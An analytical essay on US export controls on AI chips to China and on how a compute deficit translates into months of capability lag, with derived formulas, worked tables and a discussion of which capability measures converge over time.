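# How much AI capability a compute deficit costs, and what that means for export controls

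## From restricted chips to lost capability

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips require companies to get a government licence before shipping the most powerful AI processors, or the equipment for making them, to China and a number of other countries. The current controls date from October 2022. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Chris McGuire describes their goal as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale, so that the United States keeps as large an advantage as it can. The controls restrict hardware, but most claims that they work or fail also assume an answer to a separate question, which is how much worse a country's AI becomes when its developers have, say, a tenth of their rivals' chips.

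### What the rules restrict

The October 2022 rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It covered advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and certain uses in supercomputers, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The cut-off for chips was roughly the A100, which Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, released in 2020. Japan and the Netherlands, the other countries that make advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar restrictions, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). A later BIS rule added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need beside them.

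Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence for any chip above its thresholds. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if the exporter meets certain conditions. For example, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before export. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for more powerful chips, so Nvidia's best chips remain off limits to Chinese buyers, as ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) confirmed in December.

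The second change, in force since 19 November 2026, concerns rented chips. Chinese companies could previously rent US chips in the cloud even where they could not own them. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H200, comes to nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear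 that chips sent there end up in China. Qualifying US-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement. The rule is interim and open to public comment until January 2027.

### The steps between a rule and its effect

A rule of this kind reaches its goal, if it does, through a chain of causes:

rule → chips obtained → compute available → capability → consequences

Each arrow can fail separately, as the first one shows. The January rule allowed large sales of H200s, and Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on US technology, held back approval for large-scale imports. In November some 600,000 H200s were awaiting shipment from Hong Kong to the mainland, while several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to the Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia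 then stopped shipping them altogether. Smuggling, by contrast, brings in chips that the rules forbid. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 H100s, or about a third of the country's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Some compute is also lost between obtaining chips and using them. The Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, has about three-quarters of the H100's speed on paper. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that it reached about 60% of the H100's speed in tests by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, and developers complain that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented. AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle. Chip ownership also doesn't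 establish who has compute, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

The third arrow, from compute to capability, is the subject here. Well-informed people agree that China is badly short of chips but disagree about how much the shortage reduces its AI capability. McGuire argues that compute is the only foundation of the US lead, because China is level or ahead in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, and expects that large H200 sales would let Chinese developers close the gap much faster. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had severely held back Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

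(The last arrow, from capability to military or economic consequences, raises questions of its own. A country might gain more from spreading ordinary AI tools through its economy than from having the single best model.)

### What developers do with compute

Compute goes to experiments, training runs and inference, and a shortage affects each of them in its own way.

Before committing to a large model, researchers run experiments on smaller ones to test changes to its design, data and training method. A developer that is short of compute runs fewer experiments, or runs them only at a small scale, where some results don't hold for larger models. This has little effect on the next model it releases, but it slows the improvement of its methods, which holds back later models. Research published by others can make up for some of the loss.

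A training run produces the model. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, and continues with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The developer pays for training once, and copying the finished model costs almost nothing. The developer therefore needs a lot of compute in one place for a few months, and can get it by economising elsewhere. According to Blablová and Rahman, many Chinese teams do this by saving their scarce Nvidia chips for large training runs and using Huawei's chips for inference.

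A country's total computing power matters less here than how much of it can be concentrated on one model. Huawei's production target for 2025 was 400,000 chips, enough in theory for 10^28 arithmetic operations a year. That is about 150 times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. But dozens of Chinese developers share those chips, much of the work is inference, and large clusters of Huawei chips have run well below their rated speed. Blablová and Rahman therefore doubted that Huawei's Ascend chips would be enough for a leading model.

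Inference, which means running a trained model, takes compute every time the model is used. The amount needed grows with the number of users, the number of copies running and the time each copy spends reasoning. A shortage of chips leads to rationing or higher prices. DeepSeek restricted access to its models after releasing its reasoning model R1 in 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand, and an executive at the Chinese company Tencent warned that the shortage could slow AI adoption, according to AI Frontiers. A country short of chips could have models as good as another country's but run far fewer copies of them.

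Because developers can move compute between these uses, a tenfold overall deficit can be smaller in one use and larger in another. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and spends 20 on its main training run, while a follower has 10 and spends 6. The leader then has about 3.3 times as much compute as the follower for that run, but 20 times as much for everything else (80 units against 4). Comparing only the finished models would miss most of what the follower gave up.

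### Some terms, and an example of diminishing returns

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals. An H100 chip is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% of their rated speed, 20,000 H100s would need a little over three months to do that much computation.

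The *compute ratio*, R, is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, so R = 10 when the follower has a tenth as much. A *compute deficit* is the shortfall, whatever caused it. It is unclear how much of China's deficit the controls caused. McGuire attributes the low investment of Chinese cloud companies mainly to the chips they cannot buy, but the companies may also have less money to invest or expect lower returns.

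*Returns to compute* means how far capability changes when compute changes and everything else stays fixed. One way to state them is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in an input. Suppose some measure of useful output has an elasticity of 0.3 with respect to compute, whatever the scale. Ten times the compute then gives 10^0.3 times the output, or almost exactly twice as much:

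| Compute | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 |

The first doubling takes 9 extra units of compute and the second takes 90. Returns diminish, so each further chip adds less than the one before. In this example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute produces half as much, a deficit that is serious but much smaller than the chip count suggests. With an elasticity of 0.1 it would produce about 79% as much, and with 0.8 only 16%. Different assumptions about this elasticity can therefore account for the whole dispute over how much capability a chip shortage removes.

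*Software progress*, meaning better algorithms and data, keeps lowering the training compute that a given capability requires. Epoch AI's table of models includes scores on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single score. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 126. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, took just over a quarter as much compute and scores 148. Analysts compare old and new models by *effective compute*, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as some baseline counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

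Finally, the *lag* is the time since the leader first reached the capability that the follower has now. Unlike a compute ratio, it depends on how fast the leader has been improving.

### How large the gaps are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, in China, a ratio of roughly 7. When McGuire wrote, shortly after President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, US cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. Epoch AI also found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The gap between individual data centres is wider still. Huawei's site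 at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of about 14.

So "about ten" is a reasonable but rough estimate of R. The national figure counts chips by location, so it leaves out the compute that Chinese companies have rented abroad. It also combines all the developers in a country, although only a handful of developers are competing to build the best model.

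The lags look short beside these ratios. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap in score averaged 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open-weight and Chinese models are different categories, although the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's table are Chinese. Individual Chinese models show somewhat longer lags. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 146.5 points in December 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 passed that score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score. These gaps are all between released models, and developers may have better ones they haven't released.

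### Why a ratio and a lag do not give the returns

China has perhaps a tenth of the compute and is some months behind, but it doesn't follow that a tenfold deficit causes a lag of some months. One pair of models shows why. GPT-5 took about eleven times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, though both figures are estimates and Epoch AI marks the one for GPT-5 as speculative. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost entirely. Taken alone, this pair would suggest that eleven times the compute made almost no difference to capability.

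Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months later, so Moonshot could draw on more software progress, including whatever others had published in the meantime. A follower can also distill a stronger model by training on its outputs. The two companies have different researchers and data, and may have spent very different amounts on experiments, but estimates of training compute don't include these differences. All of these factors affect the lag. If Moonshot had had weaker engineers and nobody ahead of them to learn from, the lag would have been much longer at the same elevenfold ratio, even though the returns to compute would have been the same.

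Money also makes it hard to isolate the effect of compute. Compute helps a developer build a better model, which brings in revenue and investment that pay for more compute. When a strong developer has many chips, its strength may therefore be the cause or the result. To measure the effect of compute itself, one has to change the compute and keep the people, methods and data the same.

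## How many months behind a compute ratio puts a developer

Suppose two developers have the same methods, the same data and equally good researchers, but the follower trains each model with a tenth of the leader's compute. The follower's new model will then be about as good as an older model that the leader trained with less compute and worse software. The age of that older model depends on how fast the leader's effective compute, which accounts for both compute and software, has been growing. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it was a tenth of its present level about 11 months ago, so the follower is about 11 months behind.

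### Deriving the formula

Let C be the leader's training compute and A the efficiency multiplier from software, so that effective compute is A × C. The calculation needs three assumptions:

- Capability depends only on effective compute and always rises with it. The curve can be steep, flat or irregular.
- Both developers have the same software at the same time.
- The compute ratio R stays constant.

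The first assumption comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which writes capability as F(AC) and assumes almost nothing about F. The paper forecasts how slower compute growth would affect AI progress, but the same equation can compare two developers.

Logarithms make growth easier to work with because they turn multiplication into addition. Let g_C be the yearly log growth rate of the leader's compute, and g_A the yearly log growth rate of software efficiency. If compute quadruples each year, g_C is ln 4, or about 1.39. If better software triples the value of each unit of compute each year, g_A is ln 3, or about 1.10.

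Today the follower's effective compute is AC / R. The leader's effective compute L years ago was AC / e^((g_C + g_A)L), since it has been growing at the combined rate ever since. Capability rises with effective compute, so the two are equally capable exactly when these amounts are equal, which means that e^((g_C + g_A)L) = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the lag:

**lag = ln R / (g_C + g_A)**

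Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. At twelvefold yearly growth, that is 3.3 months, whether R goes from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said US labs have one to two orders of magnitude more compute than Chinese labs, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. A ratio of 10 would put a developer 11 months behind, and a ratio of 100 would only double that to 22 months.

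### Why the elasticity cancels

The function F has dropped out of the result, so the returns to compute do not affect the length of the lag. When compute matters more, the follower falls further behind in capability, but the leader also advances faster. With a constant elasticity, the gap in log capability is the elasticity times ln R. The leader's yearly progress, as Whitfill and colleagues derive, is the elasticity times (g_C + g_A). Dividing the gap by this rate cancels the elasticity.

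Take the three elasticities from the earlier example of useful output, with R = 10 and effective compute growing twelvefold a year:

| Elasticity | Follower's output, as a share of the leader's | Leader's output grows each year by a factor of | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 1.3 | 11 months |
| 0.3 | 50% | 2.1 | 11 months |
| 0.8 | 16% | 7.3 | 11 months |

An eleven-month lag is a minor handicap in the first row and a severe one in the last. Judging how much a chip shortage hurts therefore requires knowing both the lag in months and how much models improved during those months.

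*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) found something similar in a model where prediction error falls as a power of accumulated compute. For small changes in starting compute, the delay in reaching a target depends on how fast efficiency improves and hardly at all on how ambitious the target is.

However, the elasticity cancels only if g_A is known independently, and researchers often infer software progress from how fast capability has risen. Whitfill and colleagues do this with the *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that a model completes half the time. The research organisation METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. From two families of open models, Whitfill and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.454 between training compute and time horizon, and they attribute to software whatever progress compute does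 not explain.

Someone who reasons this way is using a different version of the formula, lag = elasticity × ln R / (yearly log growth of capability), which includes the elasticity again. With their numbers, a tenfold ratio gives a lag of 10.6 months. If the true elasticity were half as large, software must have improved much faster to produce the same observed progress, and the lag would be 5.3 months. So weak returns to compute can shorten the lag if progress has been fast for other reasons.

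### Illustrations for a tenfold ratio

The following figures are illustrations, not estimates of any country's lag. All three use R = 10.

| Growth of compute per year | Software progress per year | Growth of effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 11 months |
| 4× | 10× | 40× | 7.5 months |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 18 months |

OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Training compute for frontier language models has grown slightly faster, at fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That rate would shorten the first lag to 10 months.

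The rate of software progress is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates close to threefold a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, the lag could be anywhere from 5 to 13 months across that interval alone.

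The third row shows what happens if spending stops rising. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so a developer with a flat budget could still grow its compute about 1.5-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028* makes much the same calculation and projects that growth in training compute will fall from about 3.6-fold a year to 1.4-fold, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a similar slowdown because of a shortage of the lithography machines that make advanced chips, with growth in the world's AI compute falling from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031.

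An industry-wide slowdown lengthens the lag even though the follower is no further behind in capability. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute, but the leader takes 18 months rather than 11 to make the progress that separates them. Anyone tracking only the lag might wrongly conclude that the follower was failing or that export controls had started to work.

Eighteen months may also be too short, because slower compute growth would leave less compute for experiments, which would probably slow software progress too. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, software progress eventually becomes proportional to the growth of experiment compute. If software slowed in the same proportion as compute in the third row, it would improve only about 1.4-fold a year and the lag would exceed three years. That is an extreme case, since the model treats experiment compute as the only input to research.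 When they add researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, rather than 50%.

They expect software to adjust within months. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half even if compute growth and hiring stopped completely. If so, a lag of about eighteen months could be right for a while before it grew.

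In practice, Chinese models have trailed US ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Under the formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of about 4 if software improves threefold a year, and nearly 9 if it improves tenfold. A short lag is therefore compatible with either a large compute deficit and fast software progress or a smaller deficit and slower progress, and the lag alone is not enough to tell which.

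### When software reaches the follower late

Sharing software does not close a compute gap. If both developers become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap remains tenfold, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. But developers keep many of their methods secret, and a follower may need time to work them out. If software reaches the follower after a delay of d years, its effective compute is lower by a further factor of e^(g_A × d), and the formula becomes:

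**lag = (ln R + g_A × d) / (g_C + g_A)**

With the figures from the first row, a six-month delay in getting software raises the follower's lag from 11 months to about 14. The increase is less than three months, rather than six, because the delay affects only software. At threefold a year, six months of software progress is a factor of 1.7, so the follower is in the same position as one that gets software without delay but has a seventeenth of the leader's compute.

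Three to seven months seems a reasonable estimate of how long followers take to match a major advance that outsiders can observe. In cases cited by Epoch AI, several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first of the kind, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Followers could take longer to match small improvements that a company never reveals, or they might find their own substitutes.

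A delay in sharing methods also weakens the argument that fast software progress keeps followers close. At tenfold software progress, the lag is 7.5 months with immediate sharing but 11 months with a six-month delay. As software progress gets faster still, the lag approaches the length of the delay and compute hardly matters, so a follower would gain more from learning methods sooner than from buying chips.

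### When the ratio changes

So far R has been constant. Suppose instead that the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's only twofold, so that R doubles every year. If software improves threefold a year, the lag grows by about 3.3 months a year. A follower that starts 11 months behind is more than 14 months behind after one year and about 21 months behind after three, as R rises from 10 to 80.

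In general, if the follower's compute has a log growth rate of g_F, the lag grows by (g_C − g_F) / (g_C + g_A) years each year. It grows by a full year each year only if the follower stops improving. In this example, the follower's effective compute still grows sixfold a year.

It is unclear whether the ratio of US to Chinese compute is rising or falling. Epoch AI's April essay finds that the gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically, and guesses that the gap in overall compute has stayed about the same. It expects little narrowing over the next two or three years. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. But it measures compute by electric power, which overstates China's share because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. It puts China's current share at only about 5% in H100 equivalents.

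A sudden cut in compute also takes time to show up in the lag. If one of two equal developers loses nine-tenths of its compute overnight, it still has its latest model, so it isn't behind on the first day. But its next training runs, at a tenth of the leader's scale, will not beat that model until software and compute have together improved tenfold, which takes 11 months at twelvefold yearly growth. Until then, its lag grows by a month every month. Even if a new export rule cut a developer's compute this suddenly, only about a quarter of the eventual effect on the lag would be visible after three months. In reality, chips bought before the rule keep working, which delays the effect further.

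### Looking back and looking forward

The lag in the formula is backward-looking. It measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability, and with shared software it equals ln R / (g_F + g_A).

The two lags are equal when both developers' compute grows at the same steady rate. Otherwise they differ, because the backward-looking lag depends on how fast the leader's compute has grown and the forward-looking lag depends on how fast the follower's will grow. If the follower's compute doubles each year and the leader's quadruples, the backward-looking lag is 11 months, but the follower needs more than 15 months to reach the leader's current level.

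The backward-looking and forward-looking lags also differ when growth changes for both developers. If their compute growth fell today from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, with software still improving threefold a year, the forward-looking lag would rise to 18 months immediately. The backward-looking lag would still be 11 months at first, because it reflects past progress, and would take a year and a half to reach 18 months.

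*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found a large difference of this kind for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. Looking back, it placed the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier, using a preliminary ECI score. Looking forward, it projected that Chinese models would not reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch, with an interval of roughly nine to 14 months. Part of the difference comes from the choice of target, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models nearest to Kimi K3. Its score was also converted from Anthropic's own index. Still, "five months behind" and "11 months from catching up" can both describe the same competition, so people can choose the figure that makes the gap sound as small or as large as they want.

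### Where the formula fails

The formula describes smooth curves, but developers release models one at a time. Between releases, a follower's best public model stays the same, so its lag grows by a month every month until a new model suddenly reduces it. This could explain some of the variation in the measured Chinese lag, which ranges from four to 14 months. Because two models rarely have exactly the same score, analysts must compare a model with the nearest US model above or below it, or fit trend lines. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a lag of about six months from trend lines, somewhat more than from the nearest models. Comparing release dates can also miss part of a lead, since Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch.

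A more serious problem is that capability depends on more than effective compute, at least when every developer is assigned the same value of A. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 7.6 times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later. With the growth rates from the first row and equal software, OpenAI should have been almost 10 months behind xAI, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher, 150 against 147. Both compute figures are speculative, but the example suggests that software and data can differ greatly between leading companies in the same country. Distillation can also give a follower capability that its own compute did not produce.

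The developer with more compute may gain more from the same published software idea. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older type of network with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a small training run by a factor of 6.3. For a run 30 times larger, it cut the compute needed by a factor of 26. If other innovations work like this, the real advantage of the developer with more compute is greater than R.

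Finally, the formula uses the ratio of the compute used to train two particular models, which published totals rarely provide. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The follower in the earlier example had a tenfold deficit overall but cut it to 3.3-fold in its main training run, so the formula gives a lag of six months rather than 11. But it would run too few experiments, so its software would probably fall behind unless it could copy the leader's.

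National totals are an even less direct measure of the compute a single developer uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to recommendation systems, cloud customers and smaller developers.

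## Whether the gap shrinks, holds or widens depends on the measure

Two developers can stay 11 months apart for years while the gap between their models shrinks, holds or widens, depending on the measure. In the earlier example, one developer has ten times the other's compute, both use the same software, and their effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

*Reducible loss* is the part of a language model's prediction error that more training can remove. It equals A × C^−α, where A is a constant and C now stands for effective compute. Pretraining experiments suggest an exponent α of about 0.155. As long as the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, the follower's reducible loss stays 10^0.155 times the leader's, or 43% higher. But both losses fall by about a third each year, so the absolute difference between them also falls by about a third.

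Other measures rise by a fixed number of points each time compute grows tenfold. The ECI behaves roughly like this. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that the index correlates strongly with the logarithm of compute. On such a measure, the follower trails by the same number of points every year.

The time horizon rises as a power of compute. With the elasticity of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the leader's horizon stays 2.8 times the follower's. Because both horizons are growing, the difference in hours grows too.

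The starting values in this table are arbitrary, but the growth follows from the figures above:

| Year | Gap in reducible loss | Gap on a log-compute index | Gap in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 (1.43 against 1.00) | 10 points (90 against 100) | 6.5 hours (3.5 against 10) |
| 1 | 0.29 (0.97 against 0.68) | 10 points (101 against 111) | 20 hours (11 against 31) |
| 3 | 0.14 (0.45 against 0.31) | 10 points (122 against 132) | 191 hours (104 against 295) |

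All three columns describe the same two developers and contain the same information, because the logarithms of the loss and the horizon are both linear in the logarithm of compute. On logarithmic scales, every gap in the table is constant. More data would not reveal which scale is right, since that depends on how much each improvement is worth to the model's users. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all measures of AI capability on these grounds, because none guarantees that each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, in the way that each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature.

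### When the compute ratio keeps growing

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) examines what happens if the ratio grows without limit. It compares a frontier developer, which spends more on training every year, with a "meek" developer whose training budget stays at $1,000. The two start with the same compute, C₀, and train on the same kind of data. Each year, for both developers, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and better algorithms make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective.

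The frontier developer also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. The researchers get this figure by dividing the historical growth in training compute, fivefold a year, by the improvement in hardware. Effective compute then grows 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the frontier developer.

If h, s and i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, software and investment, the gap in loss after t years is

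**gap = A[(h × s)^t × C₀]^−α − A[(h × s × i)^t × C₀]^−α**

This is the meek developer's reducible loss minus the frontier developer's. It is zero at the start and then opens up, because the frontier developer's loss falls faster. But the frontier developer soon has little reducible loss left to remove, while the meek developer still has plenty, so the gap closes again. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

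**peak time = ln[ln(h × s × i) / ln(h × s)] / (α × ln i)**

With these growth rates, the gap peaks after 3.3 years. The timing is sensitive to the exponent, and an older estimate of 0.057 moves the peak to about 10 years. The table shows the gap over a longer period, along with the lag between the same two developers, calculated using the last section's method.

| Years since the start | Compute ratio | Gap, as a share of the starting reducible loss | Lag |
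|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 14% | 6 months |
| 3.3 | 70 | 24% | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 340,000 | 10% | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 110 billion | 1.4% | 9.6 years |

The models converge only when measured by the difference in loss, which is the measure Gundlach and colleagues use. By year 10 that difference is less than half its peak, but the meek developer is almost five years behind the frontier developer and falling further behind, and its reducible loss is seven times as high.

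The researchers give several reasons to think that it is. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, follow an S-curve when plotted against loss, so the gap in scores also rises and then falls. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the frontier developer keeps its advantage longer but still loses it eventually. The researchers also calculate how much text an ideal observer would have to read to tell which of two models predicts it better. The amount is inversely proportional to the gap in loss, so the models become harder to tell apart as that gap shrinks.

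But they acknowledge that a small difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. Only a tiny share of text involves elementary arithmetic, so learning the rules of arithmetic barely improves a model's average loss. Their argument also assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, which limits how much they can learn. They are unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn by reinforcement or from model-generated data, and developers now rely heavily on both.

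Their data do not resolve the question either. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (word fragments) quickly caught up with the best models on a harder version of MMLU, but that comparison fixes the cost of running a model, while the theory is about the cost of training it. Lacking figures for training compute, the researchers used the number of parameters as a rough substitute and found the result inconclusive, though if anything the gap looked constant or growing. The theory predicts that the gap for models with seven billion parameters will peak around 2027, so a gap that was still growing in 2025 would not contradict it.

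### Which measures converge

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the earlier study, revised its conclusion in July 2026. They no longer predict that AI models will converge in general, but prove which measures converge when one developer's effective compute grows exponentially faster than another's. They assume only that the measure changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises.

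If a measure has a best possible score, the gap always closes eventually. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both approach that score, and the slower developer takes longer. This applies to any test scored out of 100%, and to loss, which cannot fall below a fixed minimum.

If the measure has no maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This part of the proof also requires the measure's growth to be reasonably regular. In the earlier model, the natural logarithm of compute rises by 2.64 a year for the frontier developer and 1.37 a year for the meek developer. The difference between these logarithms grows every year, so an index based on log C shows a widening gap. But their ratio settles at about 1.93, and taking logarithms again turns that ratio into a fixed difference of about 0.66. A measure that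 grows like log log C therefore ends up with a constant gap, and the gap closes if the measure grows more slowly.

A function like log log C grows very slowly. It rises by the same amount each time compute is *squared*, so going from 10^12 to 10^24 FLOP adds only as much as going from 10^6 to 10^12, and the next equal step ends at 10^48. It is hard to think of a measure in practical use that rises this slowly but without limit, so the practical question is whether the measure has a ceiling.

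| Measure | Gap if the ratio stays at ten | Gap if the ratio grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed test | widens, then closes | widens further, then closes |
| Reducible loss | shrinks | widens, then closes |
| Index based on log log C | shrinks | approaches a constant |
| Index based on log C | constant | widens |
| Time horizon | widens | widens faster |

### Success rate and task length

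A measure with a ceiling is often closely related to one without. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. Since no agent can be right more than 100% of the time, this engineer will eventually see little difference between a frontier model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task an agent can finish with a tolerable risk of error, and will keep benefiting from larger models.

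The same improvement in reliability can look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability ε, and any error fails the task. The longest task the agent finishes half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises its success rate on a ten-step task from 90% to 99%, but makes the longest task it finishes half the time ten times longer, from about 69 steps to about 690.

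To show how far the two measures can diverge, Fogelson and colleagues extend the trend in METR's time horizons, using a doubling time of seven months. Their fixed-budget developer starts level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and then moves along the same path at 55% of the frontier's speed. Their assumptions give these results:

| Date | Success on one-hour tasks (frontier, fixed budget) | Time horizon (frontier, fixed budget) |
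|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 83%, 49% | 6 hours, 1 hour |
| March 2029 | 98%, 80% | 123 hours, 5 hours |
| March 2033 | nearly 100%, 97% | 14,000 hours, 67 hours |

By 2033 the fixed-budget model is almost as reliable as the frontier model on one-hour tasks. But the frontier model can finish projects that would take a person about seven working years, while the fixed-budget model can only finish those that would take a week or two.

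The researchers offer these curves as an illustration rather than a forecast, and frontier models have already exceeded them. Their curve gives a horizon of about three hours for February 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours that month. After enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) found that horizons doubled about every 131 days for models released since 2023. At that pace, the gap on one-hour tasks would peak and close years earlier than the curves show.

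### Delay or lasting gap

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that where performance has a ceiling, export controls delay a rival but cannot hold it back permanently, provided that its hardware and software keep improving exponentially at some rate. Where performance has no ceiling and more is always worth having, they conclude that controls can maintain a lasting gap.

Many dangerous capabilities resemble the case with a ceiling, because most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed threshold. The researchers' examples include reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through the key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. A state that wants such a capability gains little from a model far above the threshold, so it matters less that another country's models are better.

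The delay depends on what happens to the compute ratio. If the leader keeps ten times the follower's compute, the follower reaches every capability threshold 11 months late. If the follower's budget is frozen, as in the model of Gundlach and colleagues, the follower takes 1.93 times as long as the leader to reach any level. It would match the leader's year 5 capability late in year 9, and the leader's year 10 capability after year 19. A nine-year delay may be all a government hopes to get from an export control, so calling the effect "only a delay" can understate it.

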